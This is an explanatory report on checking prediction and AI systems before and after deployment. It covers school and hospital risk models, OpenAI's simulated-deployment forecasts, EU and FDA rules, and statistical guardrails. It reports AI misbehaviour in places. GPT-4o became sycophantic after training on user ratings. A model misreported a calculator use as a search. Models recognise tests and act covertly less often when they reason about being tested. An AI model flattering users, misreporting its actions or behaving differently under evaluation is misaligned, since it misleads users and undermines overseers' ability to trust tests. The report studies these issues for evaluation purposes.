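| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
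| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A rise of 4.8 points would be valuable, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. Although the state had 215,000 records, few pupils were close enough to the cutoff to be useful for the estimate. With this margin of error, the true effect would have to be nearly ten points for such a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The estimate also combines whatever different schools did with the label, from tutoring to nothing. In a randomised trial of a similar system in 73 schools elsewhere in the Midwest, which the Wisconsin study cites, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but grades and suspensions did not improve.

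The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on data about pupils and their surroundings, and another only on data about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk of not graduating on time, the same share that the state labels high risk. Of the pupils selected using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected without it. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so either group would contain about 7,150. If help raised the on-time graduation rate in either group by five percentage points, about 360 more pupils would graduate on time each year.

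This conclusion assumes that help works equally well for both groups. That may be wrong, since the readmission hospital's frail patients had the highest risk but gained least from follow-up. The difference could favour either list, though Perdomo and colleagues think pupils on the school-based list may respond better because their attendance and test scores are higher. However, the school-based list misses struggling pupils in good schools. The finding also depends on Wisconsin's segregation by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The researchers warn against applying the result to a place like New York City.

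### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

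OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, tests on fixed sets of questions had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test before launch specifically measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

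User ratings may also have helped cause the problem. During this stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Training on such ratings can create a reinforcing feedback loop, because users' reactions to one version shape the next. The A/B test couldn't easily expose the problem because it also relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on those measures.

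The A/B test may have predicted correctly that users would like the update at first. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Google's short advertising tests had the same weakness. OpenAI had also tested many changes separately. Each looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspects that they did harm in combination. Neither account reports how often answers were sycophantic before and after the update, so the size of the prediction error is unknown.

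After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try new versions early. These changes would probably have stopped this update, but they may also stop harmless ones, because testers can feel uneasy about a model that would have caused no trouble. OpenAI did not report in its accounts how often testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates.

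### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

By 2026 OpenAI was forecasting how often a new model would misbehave, then checking the forecast after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. A third model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. Their forecast was the share of bad replies. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations to measure the actual rate.

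For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the researchers registered forecasts before the launch and revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. These are the results for five of the 20 categories, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
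| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is like predicting 15 cases, or about 7, when there are 10. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

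The simulation was much better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests in 7. For example, the older tests predicted that the rate of violent wrongdoing would rise between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it fell. Both methods wrongly predicted a fall in sexual content for the previous release, when the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

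The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. For harassment, for example, the old rate of 56.0 was closer to the new rate of 63.4 than the simulation's prediction of 36.5 was. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is encouraging, but a company can't know before release which categories those will be.

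Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by changes in what people asked the new model from errors caused by flaws in the simulated copy of ChatGPT's software. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the models were similar and only months apart, and the researchers don't claim that the result would hold for a model with very different abilities.

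After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found two mistakes in the analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting them weakened the simulation's advantage over the older tests, so the researchers no longer treat that comparison as confirmed.

Simulations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure. OpenAI estimates that the practical limit for detecting failures in its experiments was about one case in 200,000 messages.

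Outside evaluators can't see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts came within about a factor of three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to *agentic* work as for the other categories, probably because the old chats contain little such work. In agentic work, a model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

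### Tests that a model can recognise

A pre-release test can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 tried to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it gave that label to nearly 100% of traditional tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

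There is some evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test, though the ability to recognise one doesn't prove this. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on whether models act covertly against their instructions. It reports that covert actions can become less common when a model reasons explicitly about being tested, and more common when researchers suppress that reasoning. A test that the model recognises would then understate how often it acts covertly.

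Predictions from tests can also be too pessimistic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined models in simulated computer environments. Most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether the internet services they reached were fake. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may take risks it would avoid in real use, which would make the test too pessimistic. If it instead behaves well because it recognises that its behaviour is being tested, the test will be too optimistic.

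Developers can check how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model did this in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in one set of tests. This measure is incomplete because, as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, but it can't cover situations that haven't happened yet. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the rest of the setting. Forecasts are therefore likely to be less reliable for the rare, most damaging failures than for common, minor misbehaviour.

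### Which comparisons become public

None of these cases isolates the effect of a feedback loop. In the Stanford and GPT-5.4 studies, much of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live system, and can be explained without performativity. The GPT-4o update is the clearest candidate for a feedback loop, but OpenAI inferred the role of user ratings afterwards and published no experiment that removed them. Only the Mexican study compared a predicted effect with the result of a randomised experiment. Its forecast of the effect was good for girls but doubtful for boys, even though the predicted attendance rates were close to the actual rates for both.

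The cases also can't show how often advance predictions fail, because failures attract more attention than successes. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and published two explanations of the one it withdrew. A company has little reason to publish its forecasts for an update that behaves as expected. OpenAI gave only one sentence, with no figures, to its report that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents had made the model safer in use.

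Researchers who develop forecasting methods have the opposite incentive, because a method that works is easier to publish. Williams and colleagues work for the company whose models they studied. They limited the scope for selective reporting by choosing all 20 categories in advance and publishing the comparison in which their method did no better than assuming nothing would change.

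## Why are checks needed both before and after deployment?

Some published forecasts have been close and others badly wrong, but measuring what happens after deployment can't replace forecasting. Measurement comes too late for people whom the rule has already harmed, and it covers only the rule that the organisation chose to use.

A forecast can compare rules that nobody has tried. Before hiring any nurses, the hospital can estimate that visiting all 2,000 flagged patients would prevent 200 readmissions a year, and that visiting only the less frail half would prevent 140 with half the staff. These estimates assume that nurses will follow the flags, patients won't exaggerate their symptoms, and follow-up won't take staff away from anyone else. The hospital can't test these assumptions with old records, because those records predate the rule.

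Monitoring can test the assumptions made before launch, but measuring the effect of the visits requires a comparison, such as a holdout group, which the hospital has to arrange before everyone starts receiving visits.

A written forecast also helps the hospital decide what to monitor. The forecast of 200 fewer readmissions is the product of three numbers: 2,000 flagged patients, a 100% visit rate, and a drop in readmission risk of ten percentage points per visit. Suppose the evaluation finds only 108 fewer readmissions, because the model flagged 1,800 patients, nurses visited 75% of them, and each visit lowered the risk by eight points. All three numbers were below forecast, and the visit rate was proportionally the furthest below. Without a written forecast, managers could call 108 a success and never ask why nurses didn't visit a quarter of the flagged patients.

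Comparing forecasts made before deployment with results afterwards shows how far to trust the next forecast. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If forecasts for its next model are similarly accurate, a forecast of 30 cases per 100,000 replies means about an even chance that the actual rate will be between 20 and 45.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the hospital skips its pilot, and follow-up actually raises the flagged patients' risk from 30% to 40%. It visits 1,800 of them a year and holds out 200, so the rule causes 15 extra readmissions a month. The total harm is

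h × (m + w + r)

where h is the monthly harm, m is the number of months of discharges needed to see the difference, w is the wait for those patients' outcomes, and r is the time it takes to stop the rule. With this holdout, the hospital has an even chance of detecting the harm after about five and a half months of discharges. If it takes another month to learn who came back and a month to stop, the rule causes about 112 extra readmissions.

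A pilot with 260 patients in each arm would have caused about 26 and had less than a 1% chance of making follow-up look beneficial.

With a reinforcing feedback loop, total harm grows faster than the delay. If each monthly update of the model flagged ten more patients for visits, the monthly harm would rise by one readmission with each update. The total would be 105 readmissions after six months and 246 after twelve.

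Checking before deployment also delays rules that work. Suppose the hospital estimates a 90% chance that follow-up lowers the risk by ten points and a 10% chance that it raises it by ten, and another hospital's trial will show which is true in three months. If the hospital waits and follow-up works, it fails to prevent 45 readmissions, an expected loss of about 40. If it launches now with a holdout and follow-up does harm, it causes 112 extra readmissions, an expected loss of about 11. The hospital should therefore launch and monitor. It should wait only if the chance of harm is above about 29%, or if monitoring would take more than 27 months to stop a harmful rule.

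This calculation treats causing a readmission and preventing one as equally important. If a harmful rule caused deaths instead of readmissions, and the hospital counted each death as ten readmissions, the expected loss from launching would be 112 and waiting would be better. A lender can later offer a loan to someone it wrongly refused, although this may not help if the person's business has already failed. Nobody can reverse a death, so monitoring can only protect later patients.

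Harm can also continue after an organisation withdraws a rule, because the habits and records it changed may outlast it. Checking before deployment matters even more when monitoring may never detect the harm, as at the radiotherapy centre, where the AUC rose as more patients died.

### The case for experimenting and correcting

Forecasts of social systems may be too inaccurate to be worth making. An organisation could instead try a decision rule on a small scale, compare outcomes with those of a random control group and change the rule if necessary. This avoids many assumptions about behaviour and gives direct evidence of what would have happened without the rule. It works well for a website testing rounded buttons, because mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse.

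But even an experiment depends on expectations about what might happen, because someone has to decide how many people to include, how long to run it and which outcomes to measure. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o missed its sycophancy because none of them specifically measured it. The French researchers could measure the harm to job seekers outside the counselling programme only because they had thought of it beforehand.

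Some reactions also take longer than an experiment is likely to last. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a driving test and a model that predicts each applicant's risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, which raises house prices there. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the initial drop in accidents.

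A short trial would have appeared successful. Nobody could have forecast the size of these reactions with much confidence, but a planner who asked how families would respond might have thought of both. The state would then have known to track house moves and to keep counting accidents after the first year. A forecast can therefore help planners decide what to measure, even when its numbers are poor.

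### The case for not deploying at all

Wang and colleagues go further and object to a whole class of systems, which they call *predictive optimization*. These systems use machine learning to predict an individual's future, and the predictions are used to make decisions about that person. The hospital's model fits this definition, and so do scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. PredPol's software doesn't, because it makes predictions about places.

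They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome that developers can measure often differs from the one that matters, as when they use speeding violations to stand in for accidents.
- The training data rarely match the people the system will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method.
- Changes to the algorithm can't fix differences in its performance between groups.
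- Giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight particularly consequential systems, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate. In their view, developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, and those who can't answer the critics' questions should not be allowed to proceed.

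One reply is that an organisation without a model still has to choose whom to help, and its existing method may be worse. Liu and colleagues cite research on the categories that decide who gets priority for housing vouchers. These categories combine health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help, and are not designed around any specific housing outcome. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues, all of whom are also among Liu's co-authors, accept that hand-written rules are often crude and untested, but argue that they needn't be. Across a range of tasks, simple formulas that staff can work out by hand have been about as accurate as machine learning.

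Another reply is that some systems help. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, also cited by Liu and colleagues, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. In Wisconsin, predictions about individual students added little to what data about their schools already provided.

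Requiring developers to prove that a system is safe seems right when the stakes are high, but they couldn't do so under a total ban on use, since much of the evidence about a system's effects comes from using it. A small randomised pilot can provide some of that evidence. Monitoring would still be necessary after a successful pilot, because a system can pass its first test and still cause problems later, as the driving model would have. Refusing to deploy makes most sense where mistakes can't be reversed or detected, as with a model that advises doctors when to withdraw life support.

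### The case for liability and audits

A regulator could let companies deploy what they like and penalise them for any harm. This would leave deployment decisions to the companies, which usually know more about their own systems than the regulator does, and the regulator could spend its limited budget on harms that have actually happened. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) acknowledge in *Regulating Algorithms* that penalties alone could be enough if a regulator could measure the harm and impose a fine of any size.

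They illustrate the difficulties with a lender that chooses between a risky lending rule and a conservative one. The lender's profit and the regulator's valuation of the result, in arbitrary units, depend on the economy:

| Lending rule | Profit, good economy | Profit, bad economy | Regulator's value, good economy | Regulator's value, bad economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
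| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The lender earns more from the risky rule in either economy, while the regulator wants the rule used only in a good economy. Before choosing, the lender sees a signal in its training data. The signal is promising three times out of four, and the economy then has a two-thirds chance of being good. Otherwise the signal is bad, and the economy is certain to be bad. The regulator would like the lender to use the risky rule only after a promising signal.

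Suppose the regulator replaces the lender's profit with a loss of 6 whenever risky lending meets a bad economy. After a promising signal, the risky rule now has an expected profit of (2/3) × 6 − (1/3) × 6 = 2, while the conservative rule has one of 3. The lender therefore never takes the risk, even when the regulator would want it to. These are the average results, where c is the cost of inspecting the lender's model and data:

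| Approach | Lender's profit | Regulator's value |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection before deployment | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

Inspection works better than the heavy penalty because it distinguishes bad decisions from bad luck. Inspecting only after a bad outcome is cheaper than inspecting every decision, since bad outcomes occur a quarter of the time, and the threat of inspection is enough to keep the lender honest.

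Penalties work better in this example than the table suggests. Cancelling the lender's profit after a bad outcome would be enough to make the lender choose exactly what the regulator wants, without any inspection. But Gillis and colleagues point out that this could fail if the economy sometimes did well after a bad signal. The lender might then gamble on a good result because its losses would be limited.

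Penalties and audits also depend on someone noticing the harm, and compensation can't undo a death. Families at the radiotherapy centre might never suspect that the model contributed to a patient's death.

### Rules aimed at the stage between training and deployment

Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule governs from when a regulator checks compliance. They divide the period before deployment into the time before and after the model is trained, because a regulator can learn much more after training.

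| Stage the rule governs | Example of a rule | When a regulator can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer may not use certain personal data | Before training, before deployment or after deployment |
| Between training and deployment | The trained model must pass a test on hypothetical cases | Before deployment or after deployment |
| After deployment | Lending decisions may not differ too much between groups | After deployment |

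They favour rules aimed at the middle stage, the trained model, for three reasons. First, such a rule can take the model's actual behaviour into account, whereas a ban on certain data applies however the model behaves. Second, it judges the company's choices rather than results that depend partly on luck. Third, if the regulator checks compliance before deployment, it can prevent the harm. Regulators can rarely do this for human decisions, because nobody can write down in advance exactly how a loan officer will judge every applicant.

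Checks can also happen after deployment. American discrimination law often works in two steps. A gap in outcomes, such as an employer's screening tool selecting more men than women, triggers a review. The reviewers then consider whether the employer had a business justification for the tool.

Gillis and colleagues say their preference would change if inspecting a complex model costs too much, or if training data closely resemble the conditions of use. In the second case, outcomes reflect the company's choices more and luck less, so checking outcomes may be enough. The end of the middle stage can also be hard to identify, because many developers test early versions on a small scale.

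The framework is also limited when feedback loops are present, because it treats conditions after deployment as outside the company's control. That assumption fits a recession but not defaults caused by the lender's own interest rates. A test on old data could miss those defaults, and excusing them afterwards as bad luck would be wrong. If the owner retrains a system every month, the system also goes through the middle stage every month, so one inspection before the first launch is not enough.

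### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires checks both before and after deployment for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls a company that develops or supplies a system a *provider* and an organisation that uses one a *deployer*. In the text published by the European Commission, four articles divide the work as follows:

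| Article | Who must act | Before deployment | After deployment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify risks and test the system | Reassess risks using monitoring data | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Design learning systems to limit feedback loops | Address loops that remain | The same dates |
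| 27, fundamental rights | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess who could suffer harm and how | Update the assessment when facts change | 2 December 2027 |
| 72, monitoring | Provider | Write a monitoring plan | Collect and analyse data on performance | 2 August 2026 |

Article 9 comes closest to the cycle of forecasting and measurement described above. Before release, providers must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. After release, they must use monitoring data to look for other risks. Gillis and colleagues classify this kind of duty as an *evaluation obligation*, which requires a company to consider risks but does not dictate a result.

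Article 15 explicitly mentions feedback loops only for systems that continue to learn after release and whose possibly biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender's fixed model that causes defaults through high interest rates seems to fall outside this provision. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use no longer resemble its training data. This account covers loops that make a model less accurate, but a model can also cause harm while its measured accuracy improves.

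Under Article 27, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and what it will do if those risks materialise. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use certain credit and insurance systems. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives healthcare as an example of a public service. Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data throughout the system's life, including data from deployers.

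None of the four articles requires an estimate of how much the system will change outcomes, or a comparison group to measure the change. The radiotherapy centre's model could meet its declared accuracy and still shorten lives. Article 9 covers risks to health, but it would help only if the provider thought of this particular risk.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 9, 15 and 27 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 72, which has applied since August. Article 72 probably has little effect so far, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them have also been delayed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

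Systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An old lending model could therefore remain exempt from the new checks even if its borrowers' behaviour had changed completely, as long as its design had not changed significantly.

### American rules for medical models that change

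In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer may need another review if it changes a device significantly. A manufacturer that retrains its model every year could therefore need repeated reviews. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

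Such a plan sets tests for models that do not exist yet, so a poor test can let a harmful update through. Suppose the hospital's software were subject to these rules, and its plan allowed any update that predicted the latest year's readmissions more accurately. The version that predicts a 20% readmission rate for flagged patients would pass, and their follow-up would stop. A better plan would test updates on patients who had received no follow-up and estimate how many patients would gain or lose visits.

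In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. The request, which created no new duties, covered which measurements to use, where the data should come from, and what should trigger a response when performance changes.

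## How should guardrails be set from expected effects?

A *guardrail* is a limit that an organisation sets in advance on a measured quantity, and the action it will take if results cross that limit. Without one, managers have to decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it, when a disappointing figure is easy to explain away.

The hospital should base the limit on the outcome it expects with the rule in use, not on the model's accuracy. Suppose an accuracy alarm goes off whenever the readmission rate among 200 visited patients differs from the predicted 30% by more than three percentage points. If follow-up works as expected, about 20% come back, and the alarm goes off 99% of the time. If follow-up does nothing, the rate stays near 30%, and the alarm is silent about two times in three. Accuracy falls when an intervention works, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that focusing on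 it can lead a hospital to withdraw a policy that was helping.

### From an expected effect to a limit

The hospital can set its guardrails in five steps:

1. Record the expected effect and its range, for the main outcome and for each harm that anyone can foresee.
2. Fix the largest tolerable loss on each.
3. Choose a limit between the result expected if the rule works and the result expected if it doesn't.
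4. Calculate how often this limit will cause a false alarm and how often it will miss a failure. If either rate is too high, move the limit or wait for more cases.
5. Write down what happens after an alarm and who has to do it.

Follow-up is expected to lower the flagged patients' readmission risk by ten percentage points. With 260 patients in each arm, the pilot has a margin of error of 7.4 points, so the readmission rate with follow-up could plausibly be from 12.6% to 27.4%. The main foreseeable harm is to the other 8,000 patients, because the nurses come from the clinics that look after them.

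Suppose the hospital sets two thresholds that don't come from the data. It considers visits worth the nurses' time only if they prevent at least five readmissions per 100 patients visited, and it will accept at most one extra readmission per 100 among the other patients.

For the visited patients, a limit of 25% lies midway between the expected 20% and the 30% that would occur if follow-up did nothing. Let c be the limit, n the number of visited patients, w the rate if follow-up works and u the rate if it is useless. With Φ again the area under the normal curve, the two error rates are approximately

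False alarms = 1 − Φ((c − w)/√(w(1 − w)/n))

Misses = Φ((c − u)/√(u(1 − u)/n))

If the hospital checks once, after 200 visited patients, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 6% chance of missing a useless programme. Other choices give different errors:

| Visited patients | Limit | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 11% | 14% |
| 200 | 23% | 14% | 2% |
| 200 | 25% | 4% | 6% |
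| 200 | 27% | 1% | 18% |
| 400 | 25% | 1% | 1% |

These rates apply only if the true readmission rate is 20% or 30%. If follow-up lowers it to exactly 25%, the alarm has about a 50% chance of going off.

The best limit depends on what an alarm leads to. If someone only spends a week checking records, a false alarm does little harm and 23% is a sensible limit. If an alarm suspends a programme that works, each month of suspension leads to about 17 readmissions that visits would have prevented, so the hospital should use a higher limit or wait for more patients. Feng and colleagues propose that a quality assurance team investigate the possible causes of an alarm before choosing a correction.

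The hospital's complete plan might look like this:

| Measured quantity | Expected | Limit | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions among 200 visited patients | 20% | Above 25% | Check the visit log and look for a cause | Quality team |
| Readmissions among 200 visited patients | 20% | Above 35% | Stop new visits at once | Chief medical officer |
| Readmissions among 200 visited patients | 20% | Below 12% | Look for missing or altered records | Data team |
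| Share of flagged patients visited | 100% | Below 80% | Find out why nurses skip visits | Head of nursing |
| Readmissions among 2,000 unflagged patients | 10% | Above 11% | Send nurses back to the clinics | Chief medical officer |

The 35% limit is meant to detect harm from follow-up visits. If visits raised the risk to 40%, one check would detect the increase about 93% of the time. A programme with no effect would cross the limit about 6% of the time. The 11% limit for unflagged patients gives a false alarm 7% of the time and misses a rise to 12% about 8% of the time.

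A limit shouldn't move with recent results. If the hospital set the limit each quarter at five points above the previous quarter's rate, readmissions could rise by two points a quarter, from 20% to 30% in five quarters, without crossing it.

### Checking more than once

The error rates above are for a single check. A hospital that applied the 25% limit to each new batch of 200 patients would check ten times a year. Even if follow-up worked perfectly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three.

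A *sequential test* is designed for repeated checks. The simplest version divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among the checks. To keep the yearly total near 4%, the hospital would allow 0.4% per batch by raising the limit to 27.5%. It would then miss a useless programme in the first batch 22% of the time, but would miss it in both of the first two batches only about 5% of the time.

A better method updates a score after each visited patient. The score measures how much better the results fit a useless programme than one that works as expected. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 when a patient comes back and by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 when one doesn't. If the true return rate is 20% or lower, an alarm set at 25 has at most a 1/25 = 4% chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks the score.

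This alarm also goes off sooner when follow-up performs worse. It takes about 120 patients on average if follow-up does nothing and about 40 if follow-up raises the risk to 40%. But it is slow to detect partial failure, and would need nearly 3,000 patients on average if follow-up lowered the risk only to 25%. CUSUM charts accumulate evidence in a similar way, but they restart from zero and will eventually give a false alarm if they run long enough.

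Statisticians call methods with this lifetime guarantee *anytime-valid*. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes some newer ones that react only to changes that make performance worse, because a harmless change in the patients should not trigger a costly response. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies sequential tests to incident reports to flag any group that reports harm unusually often. Its guarantee limits the chance of ever flagging any group wrongly, because searching through many groups would otherwise tend to produce false alarms. The hospital could use this method for complaints about follow-up, including complaints about harms that nobody listed beforehand.

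Readmissions are also hard to monitor because they take time to happen. If a follow-up visit only delays a return from day 10 to day 25, a check on day 15 will find fewer readmissions among visited patients, but the difference will later disappear. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, address this problem for experiments that people join at different times. Their method estimates how many outcomes would have occurred by a given date if everyone enrolled so far had received the treatment, and how many if nobody had. They prove that the usual mathematical argument for continuous monitoring fails for the difference between two groups when treatment changes the timing of outcomes, so they calculate a range for each group separately and combine the two.

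Their ranges apply to what has happened so far, and Lindon and Kallus warn against using them to declare a permanent winner. The hospital can avoid most of the problem by counting only patients whose follow-up period is over, but it then learns everything a month later.

### When the background risk moves

The 25% limit also assumes that the flagged patients would still have a 30% risk without visits. If a hard winter raises that risk to 37.5%, the alarm goes off about half the time even though the visits still cut the risk by a third. If a mild winter lowers it to 20%, a programme that has no effect passes 96% of the time.

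More frequent testing doesn't solve this. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes a method for comparing outcomes before and after a programme starts, with results that are valid whenever they are checked. But as with any before-and-after comparison, a change in the weather can look like an effect of the programme.

A holdout group largely avoids this problem. If the hospital holds out 200 flagged patients, it can raise an alarm when the two groups' readmission rates differ by less than five points. A winter that affects both groups then matters much less. After a year, the false-alarm and miss rates would each be about 7%. The fixed limit achieves similar rates in just over five weeks of discharges, because the hospital treats the background risk as known instead of estimating it from a small group.

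Crossing the fixed limit is therefore a reason to investigate quickly, while the holdout comparison is a better basis for ending the programme. But if the early results suggest serious harm, the hospital shouldn't wait a year to confirm it.

### Results that look too good

If follow-up works as expected, only about one check in 400 would show fewer than 12% of 200 visited patients coming back. A rate that low may mean the visits work better than the pilot suggested. But patients may also have gone to another hospital, the data feed may have lost some records, or healthier people may have exaggerated their symptoms to get a visit. Any of these last three could make a failing programme look successful, so the hospital should investigate before it expands follow-up or raises its forecast.

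Technology companies run routine checks for such errors. Microsoft compares the treatment and control groups on the same measure before the experiment began. If the groups already differed, the later difference is less likely to be due to the change. Another common check compares the sizes of the groups with the planned split. If a lottery should have held out 10% of flagged patients and the records show only 6% held out, something has removed patients from the comparison, and the missing patients may differ from the rest.

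### How experimenters set their limits

Medical researchers often need to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the usual one. Before they see the data, they fix a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they will accept. The new treatment passes only if its largest plausible disadvantage is within that margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites the CAP-IT trial as a model. In that trial, researchers tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, with a margin of eight percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment passed.

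A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring strong evidence that any harm is small. A study with very few patients will nearly always fail it, but would nearly always pass an ordinary test, which raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence of harm.

This would be hard for the hospital. To show that moving nurses raises the other patients' readmission rate by less than one point, it would have to compare patients whose clinics lose nurses with patients whose clinics keep them. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no harm, it would need about 11,100 patients in each group, even before allowing for differences between clinics, but it has only 8,000 low-risk patients a year. With a margin of two points, it would need about 2,800 in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the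 cases available. If a tolerable loss falls in such a region, the hospital has to collect data for longer, accept more uncertainty, or track something easier to measure, such as missed clinic appointments.

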